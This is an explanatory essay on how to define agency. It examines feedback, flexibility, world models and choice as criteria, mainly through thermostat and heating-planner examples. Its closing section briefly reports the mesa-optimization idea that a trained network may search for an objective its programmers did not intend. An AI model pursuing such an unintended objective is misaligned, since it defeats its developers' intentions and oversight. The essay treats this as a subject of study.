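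A harder test is to change the effects of a system's actions. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson used a version of it to distinguish goal-directed action in animals from habit. As Okasha explains, Dickinson set two requirements for goal-directed action. First, the action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for a food after being conditioned against that food, the pressing is a habit. Second, the action must depend on what it causes, so if food starts to follow a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson argued that rats meet both requirements.

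Okasha considers the requirement about causes too strict, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn such connections. But this is the requirement that rules out the thermostat. The thermostat stops heating if someone lowers the set point, so its action does depend on the current target, but it does not adjust if someone changes what its action does.

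Kenton and colleagues based their definition on this kind of failure. For them, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. In their example, a mouse on ice must go left or right to find cheese. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If someone made the cheese 90% likely to be on the left instead, a mouse that was an agent and knew of the change would switch to left.

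They then consider a thermostat whose heater has been changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. At 18 degrees, the proportional thermostat from the earlier calculation signals for 18 units of heat, but the altered machine removes 18 units instead. As the room cools, the signal increases and the machine removes more heat, reaching 90 units at 10 degrees. The loop is still closed, but it now drives the room away from the set point.

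Kenton and colleagues do, however, count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater. They say the same of many AI systems trained by trial and error, where the training process adapts to a change in what actions do but the finished policy is frozen and does not. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is a reasonable way to trace where goals come from, but it makes the test worse at excluding particular objects, because a rock that a plumber cut to fit a pipe would also be part of an agent if the plumber were included.

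### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could adapt when the effects of its actions changed, although it had no model of its surroundings and made no plans. It had four connected units. Each had a pivoting magnet that moved a needle, and the needle's position controlled an electric current that the unit sent to the other three and back to itself. The currents passed through coils that turned the magnets, so every needle influenced every other. The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the needles settled near the centre or swung to the ends of their range.

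The homeostat could also change the connections. If a needle moved too far from the centre, a rotary switch in that unit stepped to its next position. Each switch had 25 positions, which set the connections to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until a setting brought the needle back. Four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed one of the connections by hand, the needles ran off to one side and the switches stepped until they reached a stable combination.

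A thermostat could work on the same principle. Suppose it controls a machine that can heat or cool, and someone has crossed the wires. Whenever the room stays below 15 or above 25 degrees for an hour, the thermostat randomly either reverses its output or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability. On average, it takes two tries to reach the right setting. The device then works normally, and it will recover again if someone uncrosses the wires.

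This device passes the test that the ordinary thermostat fails, which is a problem for using flexibility to separate agents from regulators. It tries a setting on the real room, keeps it if the temperature recovers, and otherwise tries again, without ever predicting what a setting will do or comparing one with another. A bad setting may freeze the pipes before the next try. The method also becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. If 20 two-way switches all had to be right at once and the device reset them all at random, it would need about a million tries on average.

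One could exclude the homeostat by requiring flexibility that comes from prediction or from comparing options, but it would then be prediction or comparison that distinguishes agents from non-agents. One could instead accept the homeostat as a low-grade agent. The choice depends on how much flexibility an agent needs.

### How much flexibility is enough

Flexibility comes in degrees, in animals as well as machines. Okasha notes that much behaviour is flexible only within narrow limits, and that a clever experiment can often make an apparently intelligent animal look stupid. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even if they lose sight of it, and seem to plan the route by scanning the ground beforehand. But experiments show that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view. Okasha prefers a looser standard than Dickinson's. He counts behaviour as goal-directed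 when it is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He accepts that applying this standard will always take some judgement.

*Agents and Devices* (2018) suggests a less subjective threshold, based on how simply one can describe a system. It takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that the thermostat is the simplest artefact one can usefully describe as having a goal. A thermostat can be described as a device ("if the temperature is too low, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the target"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case. The part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves is purely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

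This measure explains why people disagree about thermostats, but Kenton and colleagues object that it breaks down in simple settings, where the description of a single yes-or-no choice is already too short to shorten further. They add that it considers only what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The measure also gives AlphaGo's move-proposing network a high score, even though the trained network, like the lookup table, would not adapt to reversed rules.

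A flexibility criterion can work without a sharp line. As Okasha says of a related distinction, there can be clear cases on either side even if some cases are borderline. A threshold could place the thermostat below the line and people above it. But the feedback criterion was attractive partly because it gave a definite answer, since a system's actions either affect what it senses or do not. If the definition includes flexibility, someone has to decide how much is enough and which changes of circumstance count, and the homeostat shows that reasonable people could choose differently.

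### A goal of the system's own

Requiring the goal to be the system's own avoids some of these difficulties, because the criterion then depends on where the goal came from rather than how cleverly the system pursues it. Franklin and Graesser's definition let a designer supply an agent's agenda, which is one reason the thermostat could satisfy it.

Bedau's explanation of why the marble has no goal comes close to this requirement. He argues that no added complexity can give the marble a goal, because it lacks value, in that its return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anything. If a creature used a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its motion would be good for the creature. Something can benefit only if it has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant in this sense,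 but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool could not continue without it.

This excludes the marble but not the regulators. Bedau himself says that a steam engine's self-regulation benefits the people who use the engine, and a thermostat benefits the people in the room. To exclude the thermostat, the criterion has to require that the benefit go to the system that does the regulating.

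In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed an account of this kind, in which an agent is an individual that is distinct from its surroundings, is itself a source of activity, and regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms it generates. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions, because it needs the sugar to survive. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition about norms, because its continued existence doesn't depend on keeping the room warm.

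López-Díaz and Gershenson's *A Matter of Time* (2026) develops the idea into a theory of biological agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the standards by which they succeed or fail have different origins. A designer or user assigns the thermostat's function, whereas an organism's parts help to maintain the organism that keeps those parts working. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore require more than persistence. A living system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, such as membranes and enzymes, and they hold that agency begins when it also regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in light of possible futures.

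They criticize Barandiaran and co-authors for being too permissive, and group their account with those that equate agency with stability. This seems unfair, since the 2009 definition already requires norms that the agent generates itself. But requiring a system to rebuild itself does settle some cases. A thermostat whose electronics fail below 5 degrees would keep itself working by heating the room, so it could seem to have a stake in the temperature. But it could not replace a worn-out part, so by the stricter standard it has no goal of its own.

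The main problem with this approach is that it ties goals to survival. A person on hunger strike is as clear an example of an agent as any, yet deliberately acts against the body's needs. A defender can reply that only a self-maintaining being could have formed such a goal, but would then be conceding that the goal itself need not serve self-maintenance. The approach also excludes most machines because of their history and construction, however well they pursue their goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that the origin of a system's goals does not by itself distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

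*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical framework from September 2026, excludes the thermostat regardless of where its goal came from. It requires perception, intent, appraisal, constraint and feedback. Appraisal means working out what matters in the present situation and why. Feedback can explain how a system moves towards a target once the target is active, but not why that target should matter now. A fixed rule is not enough, because the same event may be trivial one day and urgent the next. For example, a personal assistant might normally leave messages from a child's school until later, but should raise them at once if the child has been hurt. A thermostat does no appraisal, because it only compares a reading with a set point. However, a long enough list of rules could imitate much of appraisal, so the problem of finding a threshold returns.

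### Flexibility in a planner that runs blind

None of these additions lets the open-loop planner qualify as an agent while feedback remains a requirement. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* explicitly says that a system without feedback is not an agent, however capable it is. Barandiaran and co-authors also include a continuing exchange with the environment in their definition, as do López-Díaz and Gershenson.

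The planner is nevertheless flexible in one respect. The table compares it with the other two ways of controlling the room's temperature. All three operate a machine that can heat or cool, and the planner's information is accurate when it makes its plan.

| Change | Thermostat | Thermostat with random rewiring | Overnight planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone crosses the wires before the night begins | Fails | Recovers after some wrong tries | Succeeds, if its model includes the change |
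| Someone crosses the wires during the night | Fails | Recovers after some wrong tries | Fails |
| Someone opens a window during the night | Corrects most of the error | Corrects most of the error | Fails |
| The thermometer sticks at 10 degrees during the night | Heats without stopping | Rewires itself without stopping | Unaffected |

The planner adapts before it acts and the thermostat adapts while it acts, so a criterion that requires flexibility without specifying when could rank either one higher. Ngo's version, adapting plans as circumstances change, favours systems that can revise a plan while carrying it out. The test with the reversed rules of noughts and crosses favours systems that, like the planner, work out the right behaviour from a description of the new situation.

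According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr held that negative feedback often makes a goal-directed process more precise but is not what makes it goal-directed. Mayr thought the essential thing was a program that exists before the process starts and guides it towards an endpoint. Okasha doubts that genes work as such a program, but he too thinks that something inside the system makes it goal-directed. A salmon can swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. No signals from the stream can then correct the salmon's course, so feedback from the goal cannot be what gives the salmon its goal.

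Kenton and colleagues' definition does not require a feedback loop. Their mouse chooses once, may slip, and cannot correct itself. It counts as an agent because it would have chosen differently if it had known that the cheese was elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the overnight planner is an agent because it would have chosen another schedule if it had known that the wires were crossed. This replaces the feedback criterion with flexibility instead of repairing it, and it requires the planner to represent internally what its actions will do.

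## Repairing the criterion with a model of the world

The overnight planner can choose a schedule only because it has a model of how the room gains and loses heat. A simple thermostat has no such model. One could therefore define an agent as a system that acts on a model of its surroundings, which would include the planner and exclude the thermostat. Another option is to require both a feedback loop and a model. Either definition depends on what counts as a model.

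### An outcome model as a condition of agency

Kenton and colleagues held that an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn this idea into a definition of "functional agency" with three conditions. The system must generate actions that serve some objective, using information from its environment. It must have an outcome model, which represents how actions relate to outcomes. It must also adapt when that relationship changes, so that its performance holds up or improves.

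Each condition can be met to different degrees. The weakest outcome model is a set of correlations, such as those a language model learns between prompts and responses. A self-driving car has a stronger one because it models how steering and braking will change its position and speed. People have the strongest because they can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

The thermostat meets only the condition about generating actions, and only at the lowest grade, because it reacts to the current temperature. Miehling and colleagues list "none" for both its outcome model and its adaptation. They explain that the model is implicit in the thermostat's design, and that the physics of temperature change is in the environment. The designer knew that furnaces warm rooms, so the thermostat does not need to represent that fact.

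The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from acting and sensing without internal representations, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recall in *General agents contain world models*. A thermostat does not need to predict how fast a room will warm up because it can keep measuring the temperature, but the planner has to predict this because it gets no readings overnight.

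The planner plausibly has functional agency. The forecast is information from its environment, the heat-loss formula is its outcome model, and it would choose a different schedule if the formula changed before the night began. However, Miehling and colleagues were thinking of systems that keep sensing, and they describe an agent as containing a loop of acting, sensing and adapting.

The thermostat's grade can be challenged because of the word "implicit". If the thermostat's design reflects how rooms warm up, it may have a model, just not a separate one. A well-known theorem seems to support this.

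### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that modelling is necessary for regulation, not just useful. They hoped the proof would give brain science a theoretical basis, since the brain regulates the body's chances of survival.

They described regulation with five variables: the disturbances (D), the state of the regulated system (S), what the regulator does (R), the outcome (Z), and the set of good outcomes (G). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. D includes the wind and the bird's angle of flight, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and G contains the outcomes in which the shot hits.

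For the proof, they set G aside and measured success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible, whether or not anyone likes the outcome. The post *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. The entropy of the room's temperature is very low, so by this measure the thermostat regulates well.

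The three heaters illustrate the proof. With the window shut, the room's temperature Z is the heat supplied, R, plus the outdoor temperature, S. Suppose it is 0 or 10 degrees outside with equal probability, and the heater can supply 10 or 20 units. A timer that always supplies 20 units leaves the room at 20 or 30 degrees, so the entropy of Z is one bit. The heater with an outdoor thermometer supplies 20 units when it is 0 degrees outside and 10 units when it is 10 degrees, so the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

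The main step in the proof is a lemma that if an optimal regulator might respond to the same state of the system in several ways, all of them must lead to the same outcome. To see why, suppose the heater is unreliable, and on days when it is 0 degrees outside it supplies 20 units only nine times in ten and otherwise supplies 10. The room is then at 20 degrees 95% of the time and at 10 degrees the other 5%, so the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If the heater always supplied 20 units on those days, the room would always be at 20 degrees and the entropy would be zero. Whenever one state of the system can lead to two outcomes, always producing the one that is more common overall would lower the entropy, so a regulator that allows both is not optimal.

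An optimal regulator can still act randomly when the choice doesn't affect the outcome, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby regarded this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action for each state of the system, so R = h(S) for some function h. In the example, h(S) = 20 − S. The theorem is therefore that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's states.

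This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby noted that regulators that are not models could be just as successful, though only with needless complexity. A function is also a very minimal kind of model. If the weather does not affect an inner room, a timer that always supplies the same heat is an optimal regulator, and its constant output still counts as a function of the outdoor temperature. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem for this reason. John Wentworth's post *Fixing the good regulator theorem* adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about S, so a regulator that copied its input to its output could qualify as a model.

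It is also unclear whether the theorem covers ordinary thermostats. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) assumes that it does and accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, but denies that this matters for consciousness. The thermostat in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* senses changes in the outside temperature, which makes it a feedforward heater. A reader of the post commented that a real thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome Z and not the system state S, so the theorem does not cover it. The post's author replied that one could divide time into steps, with each reading affecting the next action.

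Conant and Ashby thought that their theorem also applied to feedback, although they considered feedback an inferior method that always leaves some error. Even if they were right, this would show only that the thermostat's action depends on the temperature in a regular way, as a mercury thermometer's reading does. The theorem's premises are also very unlikely to hold in real settings, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025).

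### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in the mid-1970s. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes it, a controller that regulates perfectly against a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them.

The proportional thermostat does not regulate perfectly, because it needs an error to supply any heat. Like the later governors, it can be fixed by adding up the error over time, with heat supplied in proportion to the total. When the room settles at 20 degrees, the total stops changing and the heater keeps supplying the same 20 units. The total stays constant unless an error changes it, so it can serve as a simple model of a constant outdoor temperature. To cancel a daily cycle of warm and cold perfectly, the thermostat would need a component that oscillates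 once a day.

The principle therefore gives a reason to say that the simplest thermostat has no internal model. But adding a part that keeps a running total gives the thermostat one, and hardly anyone would say that this makes it an agent.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator, using a different notion of model. In their sense, a regulator has a model if an observer could consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses.

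In their framework, the agent has a set of internal states. Its current state x determines its action, r(x), and a sensor reading s then moves it to a new state, u(x, s). The environment also has states. Given its current state and the agent's action, it moves to a new state and produces the reading. The observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty set of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

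The regulating set provides the beliefs. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in the regulating set}

These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. Starting from ψ(x), the observer works out which states the environment could be in after the agent's action and the new reading. The belief attributed to the agent's new state must include all of these possibilities. It may also include some that the evidence rules out, so the agent may forget. Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which its goal is always met.

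They illustrate a good set with a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose that temperatures come in whole degrees, and that the room warms by one degree per step with the heating on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat turns the heating on at a reading of 20 or below, turns it off at 24 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. It has two internal states, "on" and "off". The regulating set cannot include "on" at 25 degrees or "off" at 19, because the room would then reach 26 or 18 and leave the good set. All the other combinations between 19 and 25 degrees are safe, and together they form the largest regulating set.

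| State of the thermostat | Attributed belief, largest regulating set | Attributed belief, a smaller regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | The room is between 19 and 24 degrees | The room is between 20 and 23 degrees |
| Heating off | The room is between 20 and 25 degrees | The room is between 21 and 24 degrees |

With the largest set and the heating on, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees. After a step of heating, the room must be between 20 and 25, and a reading of 22 then gives the exact temperature. But the thermostat stays in the same state, so the belief goes back to "between 19 and 24". This is consistent with the reading, but the exact temperature is immediately lost. If the reading is 24 instead, the thermostat switches the heating off and its belief becomes "between 20 and 25".

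The smaller regulating set in the table gives the same thermostat more precise beliefs. Nothing in the thermostat determines which set to use, and Virgo and colleagues accept that these models belong to the observer as much as to the system.

They also accept that a model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state and never changes its beliefs, yet it holds the door and so satisfies the theorem. At the other extreme, a detective eliminates suspects as the evidence comes in, and the detective's changing internal states reflect real knowledge of the case. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, because with the largest regulating set, the two beliefs it can have differ only about whether 19 and 25 degrees are possible.

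The theorem also covers the open-loop planner if its plan works. Suppose the planner repeats a correct schedule every night. Its internal state is the time, and the observer can attribute to it the belief that the room is now at 20 degrees and the outdoor temperature is as forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the planner does not regulate the actual room, but the observer can still interpret it as having a model of the room it planned for, because Virgo and colleagues allow the attributed model to differ from the real environment. A criterion based on this notion would admit the planner, the thermostat and the doorstop.

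### Whether a governor represents the engine's speed

Philosophers had a similar dispute about Watt's governor. In 1995 Tim van Gelder argued that the governor works without representations and offered it as a guide to how minds might work. The obvious objection is that the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gave four arguments against this objection, and William Bechtel defended it against them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

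Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the concept of representation seems to explain nothing. Bechtel replied that these explanations rely on the concept without using the word. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the steam valve directly, so Watt added arms that put the speed into a form the valve's linkage could use. Someone explaining the governor to a person who did not understand it would start by showing how the arms register the speed.

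Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, but said that a representation also needs something that uses it, and here the valve uses the angle. Van Gelder then denied that there was a proper correlation, since the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he gave the example of a radiation alarm that has only ever produced false alarms. Its signals still represent leaks because its purpose is to detect them.

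Van Gelder considered his last argument the deepest. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other, and he thought this made representation the "wrong sort of conceptual tool". This argument matters most for the feedback criterion, because mutual influence makes a loop closed. If van Gelder was right, a system in a tight enough loop could not represent what it controls, so it would be hard to require both a loop and a representation. But Bechtel convincingly replied that one thing can stand in for another and also help to change it. A speedometer represents a car's speed even though the driver uses it to decide when to brake.

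Bechtel's argument succeeds, but it does not show that the governor has a world model. The angle of the arms stands in for the engine's present speed, but nothing in the governor predicts what the speed would be if the valve opened further. Bechtel called this a very low-level representation and distinguished it from the higher-level kind that other philosophers consider necessary for long-range planning, where an agent must take absent things into account.

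Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, measures the steam pressure, and calculates how far to move the valve. The computational governor would need a rule linking the valve's position to the pressure, which is a small model of what its own actions do. Watt's governor works without such a model. Both could keep an engine at a steady speed, so good performance on a single task doesn't show whether a regulator has a model of this kind.

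### Models that capable agents must have

Performance on many tasks is better evidence of a model of the world than performance on one. *Fixing the good regulator theorem* describes a regulator that receives information in two stages. It stores a summary of the first batch, and the second batch specifies its task. Wentworth shows that if the possible tasks are varied enough, and the regulator stores no more than it needs, its summary must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system. For example, a caretaker who hears the weather forecast in the morning might learn only in the evening whether to heat a hall or protect a garden from frost. Remembering only a heater setting would not be enough, because the caretaker might have to protect the garden. A thermostat always has the same task, so it needs no such summary.

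Richens and colleagues proved a related result about agents that can achieve many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state at every step, and does not act randomly. Its goals may be sequences of sub-goals, or alternatives such as "mend the machine or fetch an engineer". The number of sub-goals in a sequence is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

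A world model, as they define it, is an estimate of the probability that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state. They proved that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out these probabilities.

The method uses either-or goals, which an agent can meet in two ways. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it, and an experimenter wants to recover that probability from the robot's behaviour. The experimenter gives the robot the goal of either stepping left and then opening the door at most k times in ten separate attempts, or stepping right and then opening it more than k times. The robot's first step commits it to one of the two options.

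If k is 6, the chance of opening the door more than six times is about 0.65, so an optimal robot steps right. If k is 7, the chance of opening it at most seven times is about 0.62, so the robot steps left. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The experimenter can do the same for every state and action, and so build a model of the whole environment without looking inside the robot.

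If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt involves two sub-goals and the first step adds one more. For a perfect agent and the stiff door, the error in the estimated probability is then at most about 0.145. With a thousand attempts, it is at most about 0.014. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with a thousand attempts, the error is still at most about 0.05. An agent that can achieve long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

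Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act randomly and to environments they can only partly observe.

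The result is different for what Richens and colleagues call myopic agents, which only have to bring about a desired state with their next action. To do this perfectly, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work or what would happen afterwards. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, so a myopic agent does not need a world model. A thermostat is even more limited, since it only turns the heat up or down in response to the latest reading. This is the best theoretical support for the view that a thermostat lacks something that more capable agents must have.

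The theorem does not settle whether an agent needs a feedback loop. The agents it covers see the state at every step, so they can all use feedback. But the experimenter reads the model from their first action, before they have received any results. At that moment the robot, like an open-loop planner, chooses based on what it expects to happen. Unlike the planner, the robot can then watch whether the door opens, and it may need to do so to succeed as often as the theorem requires.

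### Why adding a model does not rescue the loop

Anyone who adds a model requirement to the feedback criterion must decide how demanding to make it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators, so the term does not settle the question. If a model is only a regular dependence of actions on states, a state that stands in for something else, or a set of beliefs that an observer can attribute, then the thermostat has one. The criterion would then count the thermostat as an agent again, which the model requirement was meant to prevent.

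If the criterion requires a model that predicts the results of actions over several steps, it excludes the simple thermostat with or without a feedback loop requirement. Adding the loop requirement then excludes only systems that have such a model and act on it but cannot sense while they act, such as the overnight planner. A supporter of the loop requirement would have to explain why the planner should not count as an agent, without relying on the thermostat.

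One could answer that a real model must respond to evidence, as the detective's beliefs do. This would give the feedback loop a purpose, because the results of a system's own actions are some of the best evidence it can get. However, the planner's status would then depend on whether it could correct a mistake, even on a night when it makes none. The answer also makes feedback part of the definition of a model, so it gives no independent reason to require feedback.

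A predictive model is not enough for agency either. A weather-forecasting program has a detailed model of the atmosphere but does not use it to act. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for safer AI that rely on passive "oracles", which are essentially world models without an agent attached. The overnight planner uses its model to plan, but Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

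## Repairing the criterion with a choice among options

A weather-forecasting program predicts without acting, whereas the overnight planner uses its predictions to choose a heating schedule. One could therefore define agency by choice instead of feedback. On this view, an agent compares actions, plans or policies and carries out the one it ranks highest, whether or not it senses anything afterwards. The planner meets this definition, but the ordinary thermostat does not, because it responds to each reading without comparing alternatives.

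### Modelling, evaluating and selecting

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set out three conditions of this kind. An agent must be able to build a world model, use it to predict the likely results of each possible action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, where utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome.

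Their example is a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and exercise has a utility of 5, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3.

The overnight planner could make the same calculation about a window. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, the planner can order 20 or 40 units of heat, and someone will leave the window open with probability p. Twenty units heat the room to 20 degrees with the window shut and 10 with it open, while forty units heat it to 40 and 20. If utility is minus the number of degrees from the target of 20, ordering 20 units has an expected utility of −10p, and ordering 40 has −20(1 − p). The planner should order 20 units unless p is above two thirds.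 It can therefore allow for uncertainty about the window even though it cannot check the window.

The last of the three conditions is about performing the best action, not getting a good result. If the planner orders 20 units and someone unexpectedly opens the window, it has still taken the action with the highest expected utility. Adlam and colleagues do expect an agent to take in information to build its model, but a forecast gives the planner some before the night begins.

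Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields use looser notions of agency. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook classifies a thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", well below a robot taxi that compares routes by time, cost and comfort. Adlam and colleagues defend a notion close to the taxi's kind of agency because it matches how people deliberate. They also cite an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they could choose between actions with different outcomes, though evidence about when people feel like agents is not quite evidence about what an agent is.

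Adlam and colleagues mainly asked whether a system governed entirely by quantum mechanics could be an agent. To compare actions, a system needs a copy of its model for each action it considers, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. They conclude that a purely quantum system could not be an agent. A system that makes only one calculation from its input needs no copies, so in the quantum case there is a sharp physical difference between reacting and comparing. Copying is easy in ordinary machines, and they accept that the difference there is a matter of degree.

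### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization, and the two counterexamples fall on opposite sides of the distinction.

Demski's typical case of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm. It constructs a candidate solution, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and tries again. After many rounds it outputs a single choice, and only that choice matters. It can try any candidate, and trying one does not change how good the others are.

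A heat-seeking missile is the typical case of control. It flies one path and gets partial information from its sensors along the way. Each turn affects where it can go next, and it cannot go back and try another route. A thermostat is also a controller, since it corrects the temperature of one real room without trying out alternatives.

A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts. It selects each move by examining many possible moves in its model of the game. Demski considers this use of selection the best way known to build very powerful controllers.

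| System | Compares candidates | Steers while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on a timer | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Heat-seeking missile | Probably not | Yes |
| Simulated annealing | Yes | Does not act |
| Overnight planner | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |

The planner selects a schedule inside its model, but it gets only one run in the real room. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory. In the earlier example, the planner chose 20 units of heat before midnight and 30 after, which was perfect in its model. If someone leaves the window open, that schedule gives 10 degrees and then 5. The schedule it rejected, 30 units all night, would do better, giving 15 and then 5.

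A selector's achievement is easier to measure than a controller's. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. For the planner, the possibilities are the schedules it compared. For a thermostat that keeps a room at 18 degrees, someone has to decide what to compare the result with, and an unheated room would give a different answer from a room with the heater stuck on.

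However, detecting selection usually requires knowing what goes on inside the system, whereas an observer can often detect control from outside by disturbing the room and watching what happens. As shown earlier, a planner and a timer with the same schedule behave identically overnight.

Demski was not sure exactly where the line between selection and control falls. One possibility is that only the end result counts in selection, while every result along the way counts in control. Under this version, a gambler choosing among slot machines is a case of control because every try costs money, even though the gambler can try any machine at any time. Natural selection does not fit, because it seems a clear case of selection even though it works on living populations as they go along. Demski also considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing the same system. One can analyse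 a chess program as a controller to predict how it will do against a human, or as a selector to understand how it searches for moves.

Richard Ngo applied the distinction between selection and control to people in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A chief executive can keep a company on course by continual adjustment, much as a rocket stays on target. A high-school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to do this and must first select a plan that is likely to succeed. A dancer uses control while performing but must first select a piece to learn. Selection seems to be the outer process in these examples, but Ngo suggests that people choose the plans that best fit their picture of themselves and continually adjust their lives to maintain that picture, so the outermost process may be control.

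A commenter objected that the student's choice is already control, because the student gets only one career. To turn the dancer's choice into selection, the commenter imagined the dancer learning six dances and performing them all for a coach, who picks the best. By that standard, the overnight planner's choice of schedule for the real room is also control. The choice criterion can accommodate this, because the planner still compares the schedules in its model, whether its final choice is called selection or control.

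### Optimizers, plants and missiles

Demski was responding to a definition that counts only selection as optimization. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or something similar for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer by this definition because the search was carried out by its designer rather than by the cap.

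They emphasize that this depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. They were concerned with training, in which an algorithm searches for a neural network that performs well. The network it finds may just apply useful rules, or it may run its own search, possibly for a different objective from the one its programmers intended. They compare training to evolution. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out rules that evolution selected, whereas humans also search for ways to reach their own goals, which may not include having children.

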